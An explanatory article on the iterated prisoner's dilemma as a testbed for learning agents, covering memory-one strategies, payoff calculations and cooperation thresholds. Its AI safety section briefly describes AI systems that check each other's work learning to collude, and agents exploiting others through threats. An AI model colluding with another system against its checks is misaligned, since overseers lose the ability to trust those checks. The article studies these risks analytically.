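# The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma as a Testbed for Learning Agents

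## The repeated dilemma and why learning agents are tested on it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave the game its name and its story, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. Biologists and social scientists have long used the iterated game to study how cooperation arises among self-interested parties. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also used it to study how learning programs play it.

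### The reward table

In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The usual shorthand puts a player's own move first, so CD means the player cooperated and the opponent defected. The table gives the player's reward for each outcome.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | CC: R = 3 (reward) | CD: S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
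| **Player defects** | DC: T = 5 (temptation) | DD: P = 1 (punishment) |

Other payoffs would also work, provided they meet the two standard conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*).

The first condition creates the dilemma. If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the opponent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who cares only about this round doesn't need to guess what the opponent will do. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 when each could have had 3.

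The second condition matters only when the game repeats, because two players could then take turns exploiting each other, with one earning 5 and the other 0 in each round. With the numbers above, each player would average 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best joint plan.

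Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

### What repetition changes

In theory, playing a fixed, known number of rounds does not lead to cooperation. Both players defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to influence. Since the last round is already settled, they also have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not always play this way. The economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played a hundred rounds at Flood and Dresher's invitation and often cooperated.

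The argument fails when the players do not know which round is the last. Game theorists model this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance of another round or, equivalently, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. (Papers on reinforcement learning write it γ.) A reward of 3 in every round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and steady mutual defection 10. A player who defects against a cooperating opponent gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 points in every later round if the opponent defects from then on. The loss is larger than the gain when δ is high enough, and how high it must be depends on the reward table and on how the opponent retaliates.

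Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, but so can many other patterns of play. This result is known as the folk theorem, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved the standard version for discounted games in 1986. For any pair of average rewards that some mixture of the four outcomes can produce and that gives each player more than 1, some equilibrium yields that pair, or one arbitrarily close to it, if both players see each other's moves and δ is close enough to 1.

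The two players can follow a pattern of moves that produces the chosen averages, with each defecting forever if the other departs from it. A player who departs gains once and then earns at most 1 a round, which is less than the pattern would have brought. The floor is 1 because a player who always defects earns at least that much each round.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies the theorem to a game with rewards 5, 3, 1 and 0. The equilibrium payoffs include 3 for each player, but also 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. In the second case, one player takes nearly all the gains, and the other goes along because the alternative is 1. Garrido-Merchán concludes that we learn almost nothing from hearing that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game. The informative question is which equilibrium they reached, and that depends on how they learn,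 how much they remember and the discount factor.

This gap in the theory is why Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call the game a natural testbed for learning. They simulated 2,500 agents, each with just two adjustable numbers: its chance of cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and its chance of cooperating after the opponent defected. At every step, each agent shifted both numbers in the direction that most improved its average payoff against the whole population. When all the agents adjusted at the same speed, the population ended in unconditional defection. Wolfe and Plotkin then let the speed vary from agent to agent while keeping the average the same, and the population settled on a forgiving form of reciprocity with nearly the best possible payoffs. The slow learners had kept returning cooperation long enough for it to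 become advantageous. Most learning programs can't compute exactly which way to adjust, as these agents could, so the particular result may not carry over to them, but it does show that the rewards alone don't determine the outcome.

### From tournaments to learning agents

The first programs to play the game in earnest did not learn. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit strategies as computer code and played every entry against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, this time without telling entrants how long the matches would last. The announced rule gave each move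 a 0.00346 chance of being the last, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.9965. Tit-for-tat won again, and Axelrod famously concluded from its success that a strategy should be simple, retaliate, forgive, and neither defect first nor try to outdo the opponent.

Those lessons are less general than their fame suggests. Knight and colleagues got the surviving code of the second tournament running again and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won about 31%, so Axelrod could easily have had a different winner with different random numbers. The average cooperation rate was also high, at 75%, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and had written programs that cooperated with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues flipped each intended move with a probability of 1%, tit-for-tat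 lost its lead. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of the original entries came 16th, and most of those above it were strategies that researchers had trained by computer rather than written by hand. A strategy's performance depends on its opponents, and a designer seldom knows in advance what they will be.

One response is to let the program work out its own strategy. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, does this by trial and error. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that good results should strengthen the tendency to take an action and bad results should weaken it. The program, or agent, observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, to increase its discounted total of rewards. In the repeated dilemma, the state is whatever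 the agent remembers of earlier rounds, the actions are C and D, and the reward comes from the table. Some agents, known as Q-learners, keep a running estimate of each action's value in each state and usually take the one with the higher estimate. Others, such as Wolfe and Plotkin's, adjust the probabilities of their actions directly, in small steps.

Most of the theory behind these methods assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. An opponent with a fixed strategy satisfies that assumption because, as Garrido-Merchán explains, it is part of the environment, and every tool for a single learner applies without change. An opponent that is also learning breaks the assumption, since what worked against it earlier may stop working. Many learning agents, called naive learners, treat such an opponent as a fixed part of the environment anyway.

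In Sandholm and Crites's experiments, all the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had trouble when they faced each other, because each kept changing the problem the other was trying to solve. They also had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Sandholm and Crites varied how much history the agents received, whether they stored what they learned in a table or a neural network, and how long they kept experimenting with new moves. Longer histories, tables and longer experimentation worked best, but none of these removed the difficulty. Results still depend heavily on such settings. For a pair of learners, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps the outcome against the learning rate and the discount factor, and finds one region of high cooperation, one of low cooperation and one of complete defection.

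### Why one round of memory

A strategy for the repeated game must specify what to do after every possible history. Each round can end in four ways, so m rounds can unfold in 4^m ways, and an agent with perfect memory needs a cooperation probability for each of them, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes. After ten rounds, that is more than a million probabilities. A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round, so it needs four probabilities, one for each possible outcome (CC, CD, DC and DD), and a fifth for the opening move.

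Researchers can watch five numbers change as an agent learns and see, for instance, whether it is becoming less forgiving or merely more erratic. They can also compute exactly what any two memory-one strategies earn against each other, which rules out an unlucky run of simulated matches as the cause of a bad result. Game theorists have worked out which of these strategies form equilibria, so researchers can compare the learner's final strategy with those. Failure is also easy to recognise, because two agents that settle at 1 point a round each earn 2 points a round less than they would by cooperating.

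With less memory than this, the test would not work, because an agent that ignores the past cannot reward or punish anything, and the only equilibrium for two such agents is mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán points out that a single bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation, so the memory-one game is close to the smallest in which learners could succeed at all. Giving every agent the same memory also makes experiments easier to interpret. If one learner remembers and another does not, they differ in which strategies they can express, and an experimenter may mistakenly attribute the difference in results to the learning algorithm. The discount factor can mislead in the same way, because a value below the threshold for cooperation produces defection whatever the algorithm. Garrido-Merchán thinks experimenters routinely overlook this.

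The game's simplicity limits what it can show about learning agents. The players usually see every move without error, have only two actions, and cannot talk to each other or walk away. Error-free observation matters because a 1% error rate was enough to reorder the ranking in Knight and colleagues' noisy tournament. It seems fair to treat the memory-one game as a minimum test. If a learning rule cannot find cooperation here, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a richer setting, but success here is only limited evidence that it would.

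### Why AI safety researchers study it

Developers have mostly built and tested AI systems one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this leaves a gap, because agents acting for different people and companies will increasingly meet and adapt to one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published the report. Its *New Memo*, which came out of a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, describes current risk management frameworks as unequipped for the risks that arise between different actors' systems.

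The most obvious danger is that the agents will defect on each other. One section of Hammond and colleagues' report is titled "Alignment is Not Enough", and the reward table shows why. An agent that pursues only its own user's reward serves that user faithfully, but two such agents can still end up with 1 each. The report also cites experiments in which language models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Groups of the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now far out of date, and the figure should not be applied to current ones, but more capable agents still face the conflict between private and joint gain.

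Most people and companies would prefer an assistant that protects their own interests to one that always puts the common good first, according to a unit of an online course, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*. This is an objection to simply building generous agents, so much of the research is about whether agents that pursue their own rewards can still learn to cooperate. The course gives students this question as an exercise on the repeated dilemma, first with two standard learners and then with two that each take account of what the other will learn.

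It also separates agents that stop learning once their developers release them from agents that keep learning. When an agent keeps learning, its opponent can manipulate that learning. Hammond and colleagues expect large financial or political rewards for whoever deploys agents that can exploit others, through credible threats or by discovering an opponent's weaknesses over repeated encounters. In the dilemma, this would look like the lopsided equilibrium above, where one player gets 4.3 and the other gets 1.01. They describe a 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI as closely related work. It was written by their co-author Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

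Cooperation between agents is sometimes the problem. In Tucker's story, the suspects who stay silent are cooperating with each other against the police. Two pricing programs that learn to keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues extend the concern to AI safety, since several proposals for controlling advanced AI have one system check another's work, and these fail if the two learn to collude. The game's reward table leaves out customers and the people who rely on the checking, so a high rate of mutual cooperation is good only when it harms nobody outside the game.

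## How memory-one strategies work and how their payoffs are computed

A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. McAvoy and Nowak use this form in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019), and most famous strategies can be written this way.

| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
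|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the opponent defects, generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability x, which lies between 0 and 1. Both tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat are reactive strategies, which depend only on the opponent's last move, so their probabilities of cooperating are the same after CC as after DC, and the same after CD as after DD. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a win (a payoff of 5 or 3) and switches after a loss (a payoff of 1 or 0).

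Grim trigger may look out of place here, because it cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, which seems to require a long memory. But once it has started defecting, its own defection in the last round is enough to remind it. (This breaks down slightly when players make mistakes, as two grim triggers that both cooperate by accident in the same round will go back to cooperating.)

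A memory-one strategy is called deterministic if its probabilities are all 0 or 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic strategies if we leave out the first move. During training, a learning agent usually uses probabilities between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 or 0.35.

### From two strategies to average payoffs

Suppose the player's four reactions are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and the opponent's are q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄. Each list is written from its own player's point of view, so a round that the player sees as CD is DC to the opponent. After this round, the player cooperates with probability p₂ and the opponent with probability q₃. They choose independently, so the chance that both cooperate next is p₂q₃. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way, with rows for the last round and columns for the next.

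| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| **CD** | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
| **DC** | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| **DD** | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

This is the transition matrix, M, of a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state. If v is a row of four numbers giving the chance of each outcome in one round, then vM gives the chances in the following round. A distribution that satisfies v = vM no longer changes from round to round and is called stationary. Its four entries are the long-run shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD, so the player's average payoff is

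3 × v(CC) + 0 × v(CD) + 5 × v(DC) + 1 × v(DD).

For the opponent, the 0 and the 5 change places. Solving a few linear equations gives v.

If all eight reaction probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, there is exactly one stationary distribution, and the first moves have no effect on the long-run average. If some are 0 or 1, the first moves can change that average. Two tit-for-tat players that open with cooperation each earn 3 a round. If one opens with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each. If both open with defection, they both keep defecting and earn 1 a round.

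When win-stay, lose-shift plays against always defect, it cooperates, earns 0 and switches to defection. It then earns 1, which also counts as a loss, so it switches back. The chain alternates between CD and DD, spending half the rounds in each, so win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5 per round. The defector alternately earns 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, the defector would earn 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

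### Errors and how strategies recover from them

Players sometimes make a move they did not intend. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) accounts for these errors by adjusting the strategy's cooperation probabilities. If each intended move flips with probability e, a cooperation probability p becomes (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). With 1% errors, every 1 in the strategy table becomes 0.99 and every 0 becomes 0.01. The rest of the calculation stays the same, but the results can be very different from those without errors.

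If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep alternating between CD and DC. Only another error can end the alternation. They return to CC if the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, and they move to DD if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake. The two errors are equally likely. An error in DD starts the alternation again.

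In the long run, each of the four outcomes takes up a quarter of the rounds, because every column of the matrix for these two players adds up to 1, as every row does, so equal shares satisfy v = vM. Each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. This is no better than two players who toss a coin for every move, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out. Making errors rarer slows the approach to equal shares, but the long-run average remains 2.25 at any error rate above zero and below one.

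Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover much faster. After a mistaken defection, the victim earns 0 and switches to defection, while the player who made the mistake earns 5 and defects again. Both then earn 1 and switch, so cooperation returns in the second round after the error. Over the two disrupted rounds, the victim earns 1 instead of 6. The other player earns 5 + 1 = 6, the same as it would have earned without the mistake. This equality is a coincidence of these four rewards, but it affects whether the strategy can deter deliberate defection.

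The table below shows the results of this calculation for all six strategies, with x = 1/3 for generous tit-for-tat. Each figure is a long-run average per round, calculated using the first moves given earlier.

| Strategy | Against itself, no errors | Against itself, 1% errors | Against always defect, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2.99 | 0 |
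| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 2.95 | 0.5 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1.04 | 1 |

Without errors, five of the six look equally good against a copy of themselves. With errors, grim trigger does almost as badly as always defect. At a 1% error rate, a pair of grim triggers cooperates for about 50 rounds before one of them defects by mistake, and then needs about 10,000 rounds before both cooperate by mistake in the same round. Murase and colleagues worked out how often each of the 16 deterministic strategies cooperates with itself as errors become very rare. Only three cooperate nearly all the time: always cooperate; win-stay, lose-shift; and a strategy that defects only after DD.

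The last two columns show a tradeoff between resisting defectors and recovering from accidents. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose nothing to a defector in the long run but can't recover properly from an accident. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift recover from accidents but reward a defector for defecting. Generous tit-for-tat does slightly better in both columns, but it doesn't exploit an unconditional cooperator, as win-stay, lose-shift does. Once an error has led win-stay, lose-shift to defect against always cooperate, it keeps defecting until the next error. When errors are rare, it defects about half the time and averages about 4, while the cooperator averages about 1.5.

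### Discounted payoffs

Long-run averages ignore the early rounds, but most learning agents maximise a discounted total in which early rounds count for more. The same matrix gives this total. Let μ be the row of chances for the four outcomes in the first round, which depends only on the two opening moves. The chances t rounds later are μMᵗ, and the discount factor gives that round a weight of δᵗ. Adding up all the rounds produces the series I + δM + δ²M² + …, where I is the identity matrix, and this series equals (I − δM)⁻¹. The player's discounted payoff is therefore

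(1 − δ) μ (I − δM)⁻¹ r,

where r is the column of rewards (3, 0, 5, 1). The factor (1 − δ) turns the total into an average per round, so that steady cooperation is worth 3 whatever δ is. Leaving it out gives totals like the 30 and 10 in the previous section.

With δ = 0.9 and no errors, tit-for-tat earns 0.9 against always defect, which earns 1.4. Both would get 1 in the long-run average, but here their payoffs differ because tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round. Win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.47 against the same opponent, which earns 3.11.

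Discounting can also hide how much errors lower a strategy's payoff. Two tit-for-tat players with 1% errors average 2.25 in the long run, but their discounted payoff is 2.90 at δ = 0.9 and 2.53 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.9, most of the weight falls on the first ten or twenty rounds, and most pairs get through those rounds without an error. An agent trained with that discount factor therefore gains little by learning to repair mistakes, even if its developers later use it in much longer interactions.

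### Longer memory against a fixed opponent

It seems obvious that a player who remembers a thousand rounds should beat one who remembers a single round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that this is wrong when the forgetful player's strategy is fixed. (The paper is better known for introducing zero-determinant strategies, with which one player can force a linear relation between the two payoffs.)

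If a player Y with a longer memory plays against a memory-one player X, some memory-one strategy could replace Y without changing either player's average payoff. X's next move depends only on the last round, and the average payoffs depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs. For each of the four possible outcomes of a round, such as CC, we can calculate the fraction of rounds directly after it in which Y cooperated. A memory-one player that used these four fractions as its cooperation probabilities would produce each outcome against X exactly as often as Y did, so both players would earn the same as before.

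For example, let Y play tit-for-two-tats, which defects only if the opponent defected in both of the last two rounds, and let X toss a fair coin for every move. Y defects in a quarter of the rounds. If Y has just defected, X must have defected in the two rounds before that, so another defection by X makes Y defect again. If Y has just cooperated and X has just defected, Y defects next only if X also defected one round earlier, which happens in a third of such cases. The equivalent memory-one strategy is (1, 2/3, 1, 0). With either strategy, Y earns 1.875 a round and X earns 3.125.

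Press and Dyson's proof covers average payoffs without discounting. *Can I afford to remember less than you?* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025) reports that Levínský and colleagues extended the proof to discounted games in 2020 and also showed that the best reply never needs to randomise. A researcher can therefore find the most that any program could earn against a fixed memory-one strategy by checking only the 16 deterministic memory-one replies, with their possible first moves. McAvoy and Nowak show that if a strategy's four cooperation probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the pairs of average payoffs that opponents can reach against it form a polygon, and that playing the strategy against 11 particular opponents is enough to draw it.

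A player can sometimes remember even less than its opponent without lowering its own payoff. In the donation game, cooperating reduces a player's payoff by c and raises the opponent's by b. Lesigang and colleagues proved that in this game, either always cooperating or always defecting is a best reply to a reactive strategy. The proof requires T + S = R + P. The donation game meets this condition, but payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not, since 5 + 0 is more than 3 + 1.

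### Where longer memory helps

The theorem assumes that X's four probabilities never change. At any given moment, a learning agent may respond only to the last round, but its probabilities depend on all the rounds it has learned from. An opponent that remembers those rounds can estimate what the agent has learned and what it is likely to learn next, and can choose its moves accordingly. Press and Dyson's proof does not rule out that this gives the opponent an advantage.

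A second limitation is that the memory-one strategy that matches Y depends on whom Y is playing, while a memory-one player has to use the same four numbers against everyone. For example, tit-for-two-tats is equivalent to (1, 2/3, 1, 0) against a coin-tosser, but against a copy of itself with rare errors, the second number rises to nearly 1.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give some idea of how much a strategy loses by remembering only one turn. They trained several kinds of strategies against a large collection of opponents and entered them in a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times. The best memory-one strategy they trained was roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), and it averaged 2.901 points a turn. The overall winner, which used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last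 two moves, averaged 2.955. The gap is small, but it was consistent enough that the memory-one strategy ranked about eighth on average, while the winner ranked second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since many of the opponents had long memories themselves.

The gap can be much larger in an evolving population, where successful strategies spread. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, built a player that spends its first ten rounds with each opponent choosing moves that reveal as much as possible about the opponent's four probabilities. It then cooperates with any player that seems to be a copy of itself. Against the others, it chooses its play based on its estimates of those probabilities and how common its own kind has become. Lee and colleagues placed a single copy in populations of 99 memory-one players, with 5% of moves flipped at random. It took over more often than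 expected by chance against all six strategies they tried, from about twice the chance rate against win-stay, lose-shift to 58 times that rate against always cooperate. None of the six ever took over a population of these players.

Recognising one's own kind is valuable because members of a population also meet copies of themselves. The theorem compares Y's payoff against X with that of a memory-one substitute against X, and doesn't cover how either does against its own copies. *From extortion to generosity* likewise notes, in discussing long-memory strategies, that a player's payoff against itself may depend on how much it remembers.

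Two rounds of memory are enough for some of these benefits. A memory-two strategy needs 16 probabilities, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic ones. The extra round seems most useful when players make mistakes, according to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024). For example, tit-for-two-tats ignores a single defection, so two copies with 1% errors average about 2.99. It also punishes persistent defection, so it averages 1 in the long run against always defect. None of the six strategies in the tables above does as well on both counts. But an opponent that defects in every other round never triggers the punishment, and averages 4 while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5.

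*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes how Su and colleagues used several reinforcement learners at once to discover a strategy they call memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It beats most known strategies head-to-head, and it comes to dominate evolving populations, where it increases cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) concludes that strategies with long memories promote cooperation more effectively than strategies with short ones.

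For the prisoner's dilemma, the case for a second round of memory is weaker than these results suggest. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 players who tended to imitate players with higher payoffs and had a 1% chance in each generation of switching to a random new strategy. With memory-two strategies, the populations reached the highest possible payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and in three related types of game. Memory-one strategies also did so in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as they could use probabilities between 0 and 1. When Nowak restricted the players to the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies (with a tiny error rate), populations in the prisoner's dilemma fell short of the maximum. With the 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies, they reached it again. A second round of memory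 and the ability to randomise therefore seem to partly substitute for each other.

### What a cooperation rate measures

Papers on learning agents often summarise their results as a cooperation rate, the share of moves that were C. Garrido-Merchán argues that this rate reflects the agents' memory and discount factors at least as much as the learning algorithm, so rates from agents with different memories are not comparable.

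Nowak's simulations are good evidence for this, because strategies spread by the same process throughout. Changing only the set of available strategies turned a poor outcome into the best possible one.

Adding memory also makes results harder to predict, because it can add new outcomes without removing the old ones. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium*, considered two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other, and proved that any pair of strategies at which this process can come to rest remains a resting point when both players have longer memories. Agents with more memory can therefore still end up in any of the bad outcomes that were possible before. A higher cooperation rate would mean that they had avoided those outcomes, which would still be possible.

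Even with identical strategies, the cooperation rate depends on which rounds the experimenter measures. Two tit-for-tat players with 1% errors cooperate 99% of the time in the first round, 71% on average over the first hundred rounds, and 50% in the long run.

The cooperation rate also doesn't show how the two players' moves are correlated. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player cooperates in half of all rounds. If they take turns cooperating, each averages 2.5. If their moves are unrelated, each averages 2.25, and if they always make the same move, each averages 2. A reader therefore needs the frequencies of all four outcomes to know how well the agents did. In the donation game, all three cases would give the same average payoff, because a player's average depends only on how often each side cooperates.

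## How the reward table decides whether cooperation is stable

With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who mistakenly defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 and then 1, the same total as earning 3 twice by cooperating. Anyone who discounts the future prefers to get the 5 first, and so has a reason to defect on purpose. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore can't sustain cooperation with these rewards, however patient the players are. Other strategies can, and changing one reward by a tenth of a point would let win-stay, lose-shift do it too.

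### The smallest discount factor for each strategy

A strategy sustains cooperation against a copy of itself if neither player can gain by departing from it. A player who defects gains T − R immediately, so the strategy's punishment must reduce that player's discounted payoff from later rounds by at least as much.

Suppose two grim trigger players are cooperating. Continuing to cooperate is worth R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T once and then at most P in every later round, because the opponent never cooperates again. Cooperation is stable if

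R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose an agent earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The threshold discount factor for stable cooperation is then (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. No strategy can sustain steady cooperation below this threshold, because no punishment is harsher than permanent defection.

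We need to check two deviations against tit-for-tat. The first is to defect forever, which earns the same as against grim trigger and so gives the same condition. The second is to defect once and then return to cooperation by accepting the sucker's payoff for one round. This player earns T and then S instead of R twice, so it gains T − R now and loses R − S a round later. It gains nothing overall if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with our numbers. Repeating this deviation leads to the same condition. Cooperation under tit-for-tat is stable only if both conditions hold, so its threshold is the larger one, 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, grim trigger is stable, but a player facing tit-for-tat does better by alternating between D and C (worth 7.8) than by cooperating (7.5).

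Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability x, which shrinks both punishments by the factor 1 − x, so its threshold is tit-for-tat's threshold divided by 1 − x. At δ = 0.9, it can forgive at most 26% of defections before defecting becomes profitable. This maximum rises toward one third as δ approaches 1.

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection and then cooperates again. The defector gains T − R and loses R − P a round later, so cooperation is stable if the discount factor δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P). *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) gives the same formula, but with a strict inequality and a requirement that the players seldom make random moves. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/2 = 1, so no discount factor below 1 meets it.

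These conditions concern players who are already cooperating. Subgame perfection is a stricter test, which requires that following the strategy also be the best choice after someone has defected. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift pass it whenever they meet their thresholds, but tit-for-tat generally fails. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, δ is 0.9, and one defects by mistake. If the victim retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, which is worth 26.3 to the victim. If the victim lets the defection pass, cooperation resumes at once and is worth 30. The threat of retaliation deters defection, but the victim does worse by carrying it out. This is why tit-for-tat is missing from the resting points that Bertrand and colleagues list for Q-learners who play against themselves.

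### When a player is unsure of its opponent

The grim trigger threshold doesn't contain the sucker's payoff, S, because it applies to a player deciding whether to defect against someone who is certain to cooperate, and such a player never receives S. At the start of a game, though, a player usually doesn't know what the opponent will do, and if it cooperates with a defector, it earns S.

Economists often reduce the repeated game to a choice between two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. The table gives the player's discounted total reward for each pair of strategies.

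| | Opponent plays grim trigger | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Player always defects** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Above the grim trigger threshold, the player's best choice is to match the opponent, so both players cooperating and both defecting are equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between equilibria like these. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to use either one. To apply the test, add up each row and compare. The terms in δP cancel, and grim trigger does at least as well if

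(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector should defect. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat doesn't change the result, because the two strategies earn the same in all of these pairings.

The player's estimate need not be fifty-fifty. The smallest probability of facing grim trigger that makes cooperation worthwhile is

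p* = (P − S) / [(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P) + (P − S)].

With our rewards, p* is 1 at δ = 0.5, 0.5 at δ = 0.6, 0.2 at δ = 0.75 and 0.06 at δ = 0.9. Economists call p* the size of the basin of attraction of always defect because it measures the range of beliefs for which defecting is better. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) uses it to measure how vulnerable cooperation is to doubts about the other player. Risk dominance shows only whether p* is below 0.5.

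The fraction in the risk-dominance formula, (R − P)/(T − S), predates the formula. Anatol Rapoport, who entered tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournament, used it in the 1960s as an index of how much cooperation to expect from people playing a given reward table. It divides the difference between the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection by the difference between the best and worst rewards. Rapoport's index does not include the discount factor δ, but the risk-dominance condition does. Cooperation is risk-dominant when the index is at least 1 − δ, the chance that the game ends after any given round.

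Win-stay, lose-shift does worse than grim trigger on the risk-dominance test because it returns to cooperation every second round against a defector and earns S each time. It risk-dominates always defect only if the index (R − P)/(T − S) is at least 1/(1 + δ), which is always more than one half. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the index is 0.4, so win-stay, lose-shift fails the test whatever the value of δ.

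### Comparing the tables that researchers use

Papers on learning agents use several reward tables, which have different thresholds for stable cooperation. A threshold of "never" means that the formula gives 1 or more.

| T, R, P, S | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Risk dominance | Rapoport's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | never | 0.60 | 0.40 |
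| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never | 0.67 | 0.33 |
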